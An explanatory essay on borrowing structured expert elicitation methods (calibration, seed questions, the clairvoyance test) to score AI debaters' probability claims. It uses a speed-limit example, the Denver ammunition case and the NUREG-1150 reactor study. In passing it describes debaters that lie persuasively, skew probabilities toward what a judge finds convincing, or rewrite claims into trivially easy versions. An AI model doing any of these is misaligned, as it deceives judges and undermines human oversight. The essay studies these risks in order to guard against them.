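# Scoring AI debaters' probability claims by the methods of structured expert elicitation

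## Expert probabilities, AI debate and the question of scoring debaters

Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for obtaining probabilities from specialists about quantities that nobody has measured, and for combining their answers. Nuclear engineers did much of the early work, and the methods have since spread to volcanology, public health and the management of invasive fish. AI debate is a newer idea, in which two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. Debaters, like experts, can attach probabilities to their claims, so the methods used to score experts might also be used to score debaters.

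In an invented example, a city is considering whether to cut its default speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. One debater argues for the change and gives an 80 percent probability that road deaths will fall by at least 20 percent within two years. The other argues against it and gives 30 percent. The evidence they would draw on is real and offers some support to each.

*Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK* found 20 percent fewer casualties and 22 percent fewer collisions after the city broadly adopted 20 mph (32 km/h) limits. Spain brought in a 30 km/h limit on single-lane urban roads in May 2021, and deaths on urban roads that year were about 25 percent below those of 2019, according to Transport Scotland's *Emerging effects around the world*. That comparison is rough because the limit applied for only part of 2021 and the pandemic still affected traffic. The opposing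 debater can cite *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention*, which found little effect on collisions, casualties or speed three years after Belfast city centre went to 20 mph. The Edinburgh researchers suspect that the Belfast scheme was too small to show much.

Most of this evidence concerns casualties or collisions, but the claim in dispute concerns deaths, which are few in any one city. Helsinki, with about 650,000 people, had none from July 2024 to July 2025, according to Transport for London's *Achieving Vision Zero*. Suppose the invented city normally has 20 road deaths in two years, so that the claim comes true if there are 16 or fewer in the next two. If deaths occur independently, a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare events) describes how the total will vary. If the limit has no effect, there will still be 16 or fewer deaths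 about 22 percent of the time. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, that will happen only about 57 percent of the time. A debater who gives the claim a probability of 80 percent must expect the risk to fall by about a third, while one who gives it 30 percent must expect a fall of about 5 percent. The two debaters therefore disagree widely about what the limit does, more widely than the Edinburgh figures alone would justify in either direction.

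### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two debaters receive a question, each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater learns to maximize its chance of winning by playing against a copy of itself.

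The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater who lies must defend the lie wherever the opponent attacks it, and the opponent can pick the weakest spot. This also keeps debates short. In the speed-limit case, the debater in favour cites Edinburgh, the opponent answers with Belfast, and the first replies that Belfast changed only its city-centre roads, whereas this city would change nearly all of its roads. The judge only has to decide the last point on which the two still differ, without surveying the literature, because each debater has had every reason to raise any stronger point.

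Irving and his co-authors called the claim empirical, and in 2018 they offered an analogy and a small experiment in support of it. The analogy came from complexity theory. With perfect play on both sides, a judge able to check only simple steps could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 percent of images.

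The debaters in that experiment could choose which pixels to show, but they could not fake one. A judge of forecasts has no evidence that reliable. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and a debate about road deaths over the next two years has the same problem until the two years have passed. They also saw a problem with arguments built from many pieces of weak evidence, since an opponent can discredit any single piece. Their remedy was to make debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstates it. This brings probabilities into the debate, but the judge must still decide what counts as overstatement.

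Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out a simplified version in which answers are numbers between 0 and 1, so that a question may take the form "How likely is Y?". Write *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the two answers and *b* for the judge's belief at the end. The first debater receives

|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|

and the second receives the same amount with the sign reversed. If the judge in the speed-limit debate ends at 0.6, the debater who said 0.8 is off by 0.2, the one who said 0.3 is off by 0.3, and the first wins by 0.1. The number of deaths appears nowhere in the formula. In the model this need not matter, because the judge updates correctly on the evidence, and if the debate is long enough for either side to lay out every relevant fact, the judge's belief arrives at the truth. With fewer rounds it may not. Kovařík and Carey name the choice between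 two immigration policies as a case where misleading arguments could let a compelling lie beat the right answer, and a choice between two speed limits looks much the same.

### What the numbers mean

When a debater or an expert says 80 percent, the number is a subjective probability, one assessor's degree of belief. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, point out that such a belief can be measured by observing choices. Somebody who is equally happy to bet that deaths in a city will fall by a fifth and to bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with eight red balls in ten has a subjective probability of 80 percent. By contrast, "Deaths fall by a fifth in 80 percent of the cities that do this" states a frequency, which anyone could check by counting cities. An assessor may accept that frequency and still give this particular city a lower probability. Goossens and Cooke add that, under the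 theory of rational decision, one assessor's probabilities are as good as another's. A judge therefore cannot use the logic of probability alone to prefer 80 percent to 30 percent.

For quantities that can take many values, analysts usually ask for quantiles. The 5 percent quantile is the value that the assessor thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below. The 50 percent quantile is the median, which the assessor thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. A traffic engineer might give −45, −18 and +12 percent as her 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles for the change in the city's road deaths. She then thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the change will be between a fall of 45 percent and a rise of 12 percent. Since her median is a fall of 18 percent, she must also think that a fall of 20 percent or more, which the debaters are arguing about, is slightly less likely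 than not.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the example of an expert who states 90 percent ranges for ten quantities. If her ranges are sound, she should expect about one true value to fall outside them. She would see three or more misses about 7 percent of the time, so three misses could still be bad luck. The chance drops to 1 percent for four or more misses and 0.2 percent for five or more.

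Anyone can be well calibrated on many questions by giving ranges so wide that they are almost useless. Informativeness, which measures how narrowly an assessor concentrates the probability, therefore also matters. Colson and Cooke give the example of estimating the share of a population exposed to some hazard. A range from 0.03 to 0.90 is of little use, while one from 0.05 to 0.10 could guide a decision if the person giving it is well calibrated. Cooke's model has formulas for combining calibration and informativeness into a single score.

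### Why analysts ask experts at all

Expert probabilities are unnecessary for a quantity on which good data exist. Goossens and Cooke observe that one does not poll physicists on the speed of light in a vacuum, because it has been measured, or anyone on the existence of god, because no measurements bear on it. Elicitation is useful when relevant science exists but the quantity itself can't practically be measured. Their example is the toxicity of a substance in humans, when researchers have tested the substance on other species but will not test it on people. The speed-limit claim is similar, because other cities have casualty data but this city must decide before it can collect its own.

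In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for doing the science. Colson and Cooke also report Morgan's view that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. The effect of a speed limit depends on how drivers behave, so this doubt applies to both debaters and to any human expert the city might ask instead.

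The practice grew up around nuclear power. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of reactor risk that used expert judgment where data did not exist and revealed large differences between the experts. According to Goossens and Cooke, the Commission's 1990 study, NUREG-1150, was the first attempt at a structured procedure for the whole process of questioning experts. In 1988 Cooke, Mendel and Thijs had published a technique that scores each expert against known data, and Cooke's 1991 book set it out in full as the classical model. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts instead discuss their judgments, and a facilitator helps them agree on one distribution.

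### What a track record would add

In the speed-limit debate, one debater puts the probability at 80 percent and the other at 30 percent, and each gives an argument. The judge needs a reason to trust one number more but, without a record of the debaters' past accuracy, can rely only on which one seems to know the subject better.

Among human experts, impressions of this kind are a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and similar fields. The participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each, and then rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their own area. People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94. But the relation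 between status and accuracy was not statistically significant in any of the workshops. After discussion, the better-regarded people did somewhat better in most of the groups, so with groups of 13 to 25 a modest real effect could have gone unnoticed. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results for 76 people answering questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age and employer made no clear difference, though participants who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than those who had not.

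Recognized experts also vary widely in how well they handle probabilities. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and early 2015 and found that only 87 of the 320 experts, all picked by analysts for their knowledge, passed the usual statistical threshold for calibration. A debater's manner is probably even worse evidence of calibration than recognized expertise, because training rewards the debater for making a good impression on judges.

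With a track record, the judge can count how often a debater's claims came true instead of relying on an impression. Suppose the debater who favours the limit has put 80 percent on 50 earlier claims whose outcomes are now known, and 31 of them came true. That is 62 percent, too few to blame on luck. Suppose its opponent has put 30 percent on 40 claims, and 13 came true, or about a third. The judge then has grounds to treat the first debater's "80 percent" as closer to 60 and to accept the second's "30 percent" almost as stated. Cooke's model leaves each assessor's numbers unchanged and gives the better assessor more weight in the combined answer. Both methods need a long enough record, because with only ten claims at 80 percent, a perfectly calibrated assessor will see six or fewer come true about one time in eight.

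To build such a record deliberately, analysts ask two sorts of question. Target questions are those whose answers the analyst wants but cannot get. Seed questions, which Colson and Cooke call calibration questions, are those whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the assessor does not. In a Great Lakes study they describe, nine experts answered seed questions by giving quantiles for such things as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006, a figure that government agencies had not yet released. For a target question, the experts estimated what the 2006 figure would have been if ships had never carried invasive species into the lakes, which no one can measure. For the speed limit, a seed question might be about the change in road casualties in another city that has already lowered its limit and will publish its count next month.

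The method therefore depends on whether skill at the seeds carries over to the targets. Goossens and Cooke call this a fundamental assumption and ask that seeds resemble the targets as closely as possible. They also insist on questions that observation can eventually answer, but observation cannot settle much of what a debater says in favour of a speed limit. For example, a debater may claim that saving a life is well worth a slower drive home, and no count of road deaths can show whether that is right.

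## Which of a debater's claims can be scored, and which are value judgments

A debater can earn a score only for a claim whose outcome both sides will later have to accept. Decision analysts check for this with the clairvoyance test. A question is complete if a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including future ones, could answer it without asking for more information. If she would have to ask what a word means, or which years the author had in mind, the question needs more work. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) traces the test to a 1975 paper by Spetzler and Staël von Holstein.

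The clairvoyant knows what will happen but has no special insight into what ought to happen. She can say how many people will die on a city's roads in the next two years and how many minutes of driving each resident would give up to save a life. But she can't say whether they ought to give up more, because no further fact would settle it. The number of deaths belongs to the factual branch of the dispute, which covers what is or will be the case, and a debater can give probabilities for claims of this kind. What residents ought to give up belongs to the value branch, which covers how good, bad or important an outcome is.

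Some claims involve no value judgments but still can't be scored, because they concern quantities that nobody could observe, even in theory. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a parameter for the spacing of fractures in a model of fluids moving through rock. Real fractures vary in size, length and direction, so the parameter is a convenient summary that nobody could measure, and an expert should instead estimate a physical quantity, such as the permeability of the fractures. Traffic models can also have such parameters, for example an exponent that links average speed to deaths, so a debater who wants a score should forecast the speeds and the deaths instead.

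### Three claims rewritten

Suppose the debater who favours the 30 km/h limit says, "It will make our streets safer." The clairvoyant would ask whether "safer" means fewer deaths, fewer injuries or less fear of traffic. If the debater picks deaths, the claim becomes the one in the running example, that road deaths will fall by at least 20 percent within two years. She would still want to know which earlier years to compare, which roads to include, and whether to count a cyclist who dies in hospital six weeks after a crash. She could answer this version:

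"In the 24 months after the limit takes effect, the police will record 16 or fewer deaths from collisions on public roads inside the city boundary, counting anyone who dies within 30 days."

The opponent says, "Drivers will just ignore it." Here the trouble is a word that sounds like a plain fact but has no unit. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, deals with a similar problem on panels of military experts, who have to judge what a warlord might do or how successful a plan might be. It suggests recasting such judgments as quantities, for instance by asking how many times out of ten the warlord would choose one course over another. For drivers, the quantity could be a share of cars:

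"In the sixth month, more than half of the cars passing the city's speed counters on the affected streets will be going faster than 35 km/h."

The opponent's next claim is that the buses will grind to a halt. Nobody believes this literally, so the clairvoyant would ask how much slower they must get, on which routes and at what times. A version that passes is:

"The average end-to-end weekday journey on the ten busiest routes, measured from the operator's tracking data, will take at least three minutes longer in the first full year than in the year before."

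All three rewritten claims are narrower than what the debaters first said. The street-safety claim, for example, no longer covers injuries, though a limit could cut injuries and leave deaths unchanged. A debater that rewrites its own claim also has an incentive to choose an easy version. "Buses will take at least one second longer" would pass the test and would almost certainly come true, but it is useless to the city. It would be safer for an analyst to settle the wording before either debater gives a probability, and for the judge to ask whether the narrower claim still matters to the decision.

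"The limit will save lives" is harder to turn into a claim that can be scored. It compares the city under the new limit with the same city under the old one, and nobody will ever observe both, so it has to be treated separately, with other claims that never resolve.

### Words that carry a value

"Safe" is harder to score than "ignore", because even a precise measurement does not settle whether something is safe. Suppose the debater in favour says the city's roads will be safe under the new limit, and everybody in the room agrees that the number of deaths over two years will follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 16. They have no factual disagreement left, but the probability each person gives to the roads being "safe" still depends on how many deaths that person will accept.

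| Most deaths in two years that still count as "safe" | Probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 87 percent |
| 16 | 57 percent |
| 12 | 19 percent |
| 0 | about 1 in 9 million |

The debater's claim therefore combines probabilities, which outcomes can test, with a threshold for what counts as safe, which somebody has to choose. No count of deaths can show that 12 was the right threshold and 16 the wrong one. If nobody fixes the threshold in advance, the debater can call 19 deaths safe, its opponent can call 11 unsafe, and both can claim to have been right. To prevent this, the debater can give probabilities for several thresholds, and the council, or whoever answers to the residents, can pick one.

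"Harmful" and "reasonable" work the same way. "The limit will harm local shops" contains a forecast about revenue and a decision about how many shops must lose how much before it counts as harm. "Drivers will face only a reasonable delay" contains a forecast in minutes and a view about what drivers owe to pedestrians. A quick test for a hidden threshold is whether two people who agreed on every number could still disagree about the sentence.

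A debater can also turn a value question into a factual one by predicting how people will answer it. The claim "At least 60 percent of residents will say in the city's survey that the slower journeys were worth it" passes the clairvoyance test. A good record on such claims would show skill at predicting residents' answers, but it would give the debater no authority on what residents should think.

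### Police ammunition in Denver

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They argued that the old bullet too often left a wounded person able to shoot back. Civil liberties and minority groups replied that the new one caused far worse injuries, and a proposed ordinance (*Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police*, 1974) would have banned it. Both sides brought in ballistics experts. Because people argued for or against a particular bullet as a whole, experts who backed one were also judging how much a suspect's injuries matter, and councillors who did so were guessing about ballistics.

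The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published the case in 1976, split the work in two. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* discusses what they did in some detail. They first found out from the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered to them. There were three: stopping effectiveness, meaning the chance that a person hit in the torso could not return fire; the severity of the injury; and the threat to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each effect, without having to say which bullet the city should buy. Officials and citizens judged how much each effect mattered, without having to know anything about ballistics. A formula combined the two sets of judgments:

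overall score = *a* × stopping effectiveness + *b* × mildness of injury + *c* × safety of bystanders

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights that officials and citizens give to each effect, and the ratings come from the experts. They could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted all three effects equally. The bullet that then scored highest stopped people more effectively than the one in use, caused less severe injuries and threatened bystanders less. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

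In the experts' ratings, injury and danger to bystanders both increased with how deeply a bullet penetrates, while stopping effectiveness increased with the width of the wound. A bullet could therefore do well on all three, although the public argument had assumed that a bullet which stops people better must also injure them worse. This also explains why the disagreement over importance mattered less than one might expect. A bullet that is better than the old one on every effect is better overall, whatever positive values *a*, *b* and *c* take. These values mattered only for choosing among the new candidates, and giving each effect the same importance there was itself a value judgment, because it treated a suspect's injuries as equal in importance to a bystander's.

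A speed limit probably does involve a trade-off between fewer deaths and shorter journeys. The Denver procedure also relied on the experts' ratings without first testing the experts on bullets whose effects were already known. Scoring debaters on seed questions would add that step.

### The science court

In the same year a more ambitious plan to separate facts from values was under discussion in Washington. A task force of the President's advisory group on science and technology proposed an experimental science court. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had been promoting the idea since the 1960s. Scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute would argue their case and question each other's evidence at a public hearing under a neutral referee. A panel of scientist judges would then state what was known and what was not. Kantrowitz (1977) wrote in *Science Court Experiment* that the court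 would make no decisions or recommendations about public action. Its findings were meant to help non-scientists decide for themselves.

The science court plan looks much like AI debate with the value branch removed, and its critics doubted that the branch could be removed so cleanly. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur, 1981) imagines an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons of it a year has harmful effects. Supporters deny this, and the dispute goes to a science court. The judges can't rule on the claim without deciding which changes in the body count as harm. Their supposedly factual finding would then include their own threshold for harm, backed by the authority of science. Critics also feared that a ruling on the facts would draw public attention away from questions the court could not hear, such as who would profit from a technology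 and who would live next to it.

A science court could fix Mazur's example by making the opponent name a measurable effect, as the speed-limit debaters had to. But Mazur adds that it is intrinsically difficult to show that something has no effect, and better wording does not solve that problem. If the judges require strong evidence before saying that apple juice raises blood sugar, a real effect may go unreported for years, but if they accept weak evidence, they may alarm people needlessly. The court would have to choose between these risks.

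### Whether accepting a fact involves a value

That difficulty falls under a general argument that Rudner (1953) made in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work, not only as citizens or parents.

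The choice is easy to see in statistical tests. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect when there is none, and Rudner cites a statistics textbook's remark that there is nothing sacred about that figure. Later philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk."

In the speed-limit debate, this argument applies to the verdict, because a judge who declares that the limit will cut deaths has accepted a hypothesis. Two judges could agree about all the evidence and still name different winners. One might accept the claim at a probability of 60 percent, thinking that a needless limit does little harm and a missed chance to save lives does a great deal. Another might require 90 percent. The argument also applies to a debater who says flatly that "the studies show no effect", because that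 debater has decided for everyone how much evidence is enough.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Jeffrey uses the Bayes criterion, which says to take the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

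To take invented numbers, suppose the batch has a 90 percent chance of being clean and that, for a child, a contaminated dose is 99 times as bad as a clean dose is good. The physician should then use the vaccine only if the chance of a clean batch is above 99 percent. If the ratio for a monkey is 3 to 1, the vet needs only 75 percent. A scientist who "accepts" the vaccine misleads the physician, and one who "rejects" it misleads the vet, but one who reports 90 percent lets each apply their own values. Jeffrey notes that choosing the strictest standard to be safe doesn't help, because it would be wrong for every user with less at stake.

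The same reasoning supports asking debaters for probabilities and leaving thresholds to the city. If a debater gives a 57 percent chance of 16 or fewer deaths, the council can weigh that against the longer bus journeys and decide whether 57 percent is enough. MacGillivray (2019) argues for a similar separation in risk assessment. He accepts that value judgments are necessary but wants them made in a structured analysis of the decision, where people can see them, rather than scattered informally through the assessment.

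Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them. He argued that to determine that a probability is 90 percent is to accept the hypothesis that it is 90 percent, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's argument among the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and that such a theory would be hard to use in practice even if someone produced it. Finally, he admitted that his view bears little resemblance to ordinary science, since electrodynamics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them probabilities.

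Rudner's reply is much weaker for debaters with a track record. When a debater says 80 percent, nobody has to accept that 80 percent is correct, because outcomes will gradually show how far to trust that debater's numbers. The problem returns when an analyst declares a debater well calibrated. How many of Colson and Cooke's experts passed depends on the pass mark, and where to set it depends on whether it is worse to trust a bad forecaster or to ignore a good one. Jeffrey would presumably advise publishing the score and letting each user decide.

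### Values in the question, the model and the evidence

Later critics argue that values influence research before anyone states a probability. Douglas (2000) revived the argument from inductive risk and extended it to the choice of method, the description of the data and the interpretation of results, using studies of the toxic chemical dioxin as her example. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* similarly argues that weighing the consequences of error is part of formulating the evidence itself.

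In the speed-limit debate, the normal number of deaths is such a choice. The example assumes 20 in two years. Suppose that figure excludes the pandemic years, when traffic was light, and that including them lowers it to 18. If the limit has no effect, the lower baseline raises the chance of 16 or fewer deaths from 22 to about 38 percent. Both baselines are defensible. An analyst who strongly wants to avoid crediting a useless limit has a reason to prefer the lower one, because it makes a fall to 16 weaker evidence that the limit works. A debater could honestly report a probability that has such a preference built into it.

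Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, contends that the argument does not show that a scientist who reasons perfectly by the rules of probability has to make value judgments. That may well be right, but it helps little when a city has to work with actual debaters. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* is more useful here because it says when Jeffrey's ideal is achievable. Choices of method must add little uncertainty of their own, and people must be unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the probabilities. It finds climate science unsuited to the ideal. AI debate looks more open to manipulation than climate science, since a debater gains by shifting its probability towards whatever the judge will find persuasive.

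Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers make value judgments when they communicate results to policymakers. For instance, an adviser who turns 57 percent into "likely" has decided that understating the chance would be worse than overstating it. Debaters can avoid this by giving the number itself, though the judge may well round it the same way in private.

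Scoring can correct some of this. If a debater's bias against speed limits leads it to choose a low baseline, and that baseline gives worse forecasts, it will score worse across many cities, just as it would if the error came from a bad model or carelessness. But this works only for claims that resolve, and only for questions that somebody thought to ask. A debater can have an excellent record on road deaths while nobody asks it about bus delays, or about the residential streets that drivers will use as short cuts. Choosing what to ask is a value judgment that scoring can't detect, so the people who answer to the residents need to write the list of questions themselves, before the debaters start work.

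## How the NUREG-1150 reactor study obtained probabilities from experts

In NUREG-1150, whose final version is titled *Severe Accident Risks*, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied the risk of core-melt accidents at five American plants. To calculate that risk, its analysts needed probabilities for events that had rarely or never happened, such as a hot pipe failing before the reactor vessel did. They also had to show how uncertain their results were, because critics had faulted the NRC's 1975 study for not doing so.

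The analysts had already used expert judgment in a first draft, and a review panel, the Kouts Committee, commented on it in 1987. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the later procedure as a response to those comments and to the Lewis Committee's 1978 criticism of the 1975 study. According to Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, critics had found the earlier work lacking in diversity of expert opinion, up-to-date elicitation methods with training against bias, and complete, clear documentation. These criticisms suggest that readers of the earlier work could not tell whether other experts or better questions would have produced different numbers.

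The revised procedure had ten steps. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) describes them and includes the full record of one panel, which dealt with events inside the reactor vessel.

### Choosing the issues and the experts

The risk calculation had far more uncertain inputs than any panel could study. The staff first drew up a short list of issues from the draft's results, smaller calculations and earlier risk studies. An issue could get onto the list because it might change the risk a great deal, because the draft had treated it poorly, or because specialists argued about it even though it seemed to matter little. The experts received this list and a second one of rejected issues, with reasons, and could move items between them. This kept the experts from spending months on minor issues and the staff from quietly leaving out an awkward question.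 The five panels on the course of an accident after core damage ended up with 31 issues.

One of the in-vessel panel's six issues was whether a pipe called the hot leg, or the surge line attached to it, would break before the reactor vessel did. The hot leg carries hot water from the reactor to the steam generators. In the accident the panel considered first, the steam generators have boiled dry, nobody can add water, and the core overheats at full pressure. A vessel that fails at high pressure can spray molten core into the containment building. A broken pipe would leak badly, but it may prevent this by letting the pressure fall.

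For the second step, the staff asked more than 20 organisations, including utilities, reactor makers, laboratories and a state nuclear safety department, to nominate experts. They wanted people with a record of relevant work and no stake in the findings, from as many kinds of employer as possible. A panel drawn from one laboratory might share that laboratory's computer model and its mistakes.

The in-vessel panel had nine members, three of whom answered the hot leg question. One worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which was directing much of the study. Another worked at Westinghouse, which had designed the type of reactor in question, and the third worked at a consulting firm. Harper and colleagues admit that they couldn't meet every criterion for every expert and issue. According to a companion volume from the NRC, the project staff served as the panel on some questions about how often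 cores would be damaged.

### Training and presenting the issue

Engineers may know their subject well without knowing how to state a probability, so the third step was a half-day training session. Stephen Hora of the University of Hawaii taught the in-vessel panel two ways to build a probability distribution. An expert can divide the possible values into intervals and give each a probability, or can start from a probability and name the value that goes with it, beginning with the median. Hora also covered common errors, such as giving ranges that are too narrow, holding too closely to a first guess, and deferring to a dominant member of a group.

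The participants then took a quiz of 16 assessment tasks and discussed the results the next morning. Most had been overconfident. The staff hoped that participants who saw this in their own answers would widen their ranges, but did not use the quiz to score anyone. Harper and colleagues state that the study did not try to calibrate its experts mathematically.

Next, staff analysts presented each issue to the panel, with the available data, the computer models and a suggested way of breaking the question into parts. The aim was for everyone to answer the same question. For the hot leg, the analysts defined three accidents, which differed in how much pressure remained and whether the steam generators still had water. The experts thought a break in the third accident so unlikely that they gave no distributions for it.

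The analysts usually left their own probabilities out of the presentation so that the experts would not start from them. But one expert still built his first analysis on a figure from the staff's paper on the hot leg, which mentioned 1,200 K (about 930°C) as the temperature at which the steel would slowly stretch and rupture.

### Preparation and discussion

In the fifth step, the experts had two or three months to work on their own. They returned with their own calculations and, if they disliked the staff's breakdown of the problem, with an alternative. This guards against snap answers and against experts appearing to agree only because they all used the same model.

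The three hot leg experts, recorded as A, B and C, broke the problem down differently. Expert A asked how hot the pipes would get before the flow of hot gas from the core stopped, and how likely the steel was to fail at each temperature. Expert B compared how long the pipes would stay hot with how long they could withstand the heat. Expert C asked how much hydrogen the overheated core would produce, since the reaction that makes hydrogen also gives off heat, and how long the vessel would last after the core slumped to the bottom.

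In the sixth step, the experts presented their work to one another in a structured, chaired meeting. It was meant to let them hear results they might have missed without pressing them to agree. Expert B, who had started from 1,200 K, settled on 1,100 K and adjusted his times after Expert A proposed that a pipe would fail if it stayed at 1,000 K for six minutes.

The discussion had a larger effect on the estimates for the second accident, in which a seal on a coolant pump fails early and the pressure drops. Expert A had run a computer simulation of this accident. Expert B put the probability of a break at only 0.3 percent and said he would have put it higher without A's simulation. But A was uneasy about relying on a single run and wanted more runs. Sharing evidence probably improved B's answer, but it also meant that an error in one simulation could mislead both experts.

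### Private elicitation

In the seventh step, each expert normally met for about two hours with two analysts, one trained in probability and the other familiar with the reactor issue. A few sessions had two experts because the study was short of probability specialists. The analysts asked for the reasoning behind each number and checked that the numbers were consistent with one another. The sessions produced probability distributions with explanations. Meeting privately made it easier for experts to disagree with senior colleagues, and the questioning caught gaps in their logic.

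The hot leg answers are probabilities about a probability. The experts did not know the physics well enough to say how often the pipes would break if the same accident happened many times, so they assigned probabilities to the possible frequencies, from never to always.

Expert A based his distribution for the frequency of failure on how hot he thought the pipes would get. He gave a 10 percent chance that they would stay at or below 900 K, where he thought they could not fail, so he put 10 percent on a failure frequency of zero. He gave a 20 percent chance that they would stay at or below 1,000 K, where he thought failure had even odds, so he put 20 percent on a frequency of one half or less. He gave a 50 percent chance that they would pass 1,200 K, where he thought failure was certain. As a check, he had also estimated the overall chance of a break directly, at 67 to 75 percent. The mean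 of his distribution is 77 percent.

Expert B thought the physics would either always break a pipe or never break one, and gave "always" a probability of 65 percent. Expert C was the most confident that a pipe would break, though he put less weight than the others on absolute certainty.

| Belief about how often a pipe breaks first | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
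| Never | 10% | 35% | under 1% | 14% |
| Half the time or less | 20% | 35% | 5% | 21% |
| Nine times in ten or less | 35% | 35% | 34% | 35% |
| Always | 50% | 65% | 20% | 44% |
| Mean chance of a break | 77% | 65% | 87% | 76% |

The bottom row is calculated from the published distributions.

### Recombination, review and documentation

In the eighth step, the staff combined the experts' answers into one distribution for the risk model. They first had to put the answers in the same form, which was awkward when experts had split an issue into different cases. If an expert had not answered for a case or a close equivalent, the staff used the average of the other experts' answers. They did this as little as possible, because it makes the experts appear to agree more than they do.

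The staff then averaged the experts' cumulative probabilities at each possible value, which is a linear pool with equal weights. For "half the time or less", the three experts' 20, 35 and 5 percent average to 20 percent. The published figure is 21 percent because they combined the answers on this issue by random sampling, with each expert equally represented, to preserve the link between C's answer and hydrogen production.

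Harper and colleagues summarize the first accident as having an approximately 99 percent probability of a pipe break, which is the median of the panel's combined distribution. The chance that a pipe breaks in one such accident is the mean, about 76 percent. Anyone who cited the 99 percent would quote the report correctly but greatly overstate the panel's confidence.

In the ninth step, the staff sent each expert a written account of his session so that he could correct anything they had misunderstood. A few did not reply, and the staff took their silence as approval, which weakens the check.

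For the last step, documentation, the staff recorded the discussions on video and printed each expert's reasoning next to his numbers, so that a reader could trace a combined figure back to the arguments behind it. The written reasons show, for example, that B expected the surge line to break first every time, while C expected the hot leg to. Either break would have released the pressure, so the disagreement made no difference to the study, but it would matter to someone deciding which pipe to reinforce.

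The record names the experts but doesn't directly link their names to the letters that identify them. This gave them some freedom to be frank, though a careful reader can sometimes guess their identities from the papers they cite as their own. The NRC also opened its own work to inspection. In 1991 its staff sent the commissioners a volume containing the comments on both drafts and replies to them (Taylor 1991, *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*).

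### Equal weights, for and against

The staff weighted the experts equally because they wanted to show the whole range of risk that informed people found plausible, not to find a best estimate or reduce the uncertainty. They believed that equal weights represented that range completely. On this view, any disagreement among the three hot leg experts should appear in the risk calculation.

Equal weights also had a practical justification. Severe accidents are too rare to give anyone a track record, and weights based on reputation would have been hard to defend. Still, the staff could have looked for other questions with known answers. For example, an unpublished laboratory measurement of how long pipe steel lasts at 1,100 K would have been a reasonable seed question for the hot leg panel.

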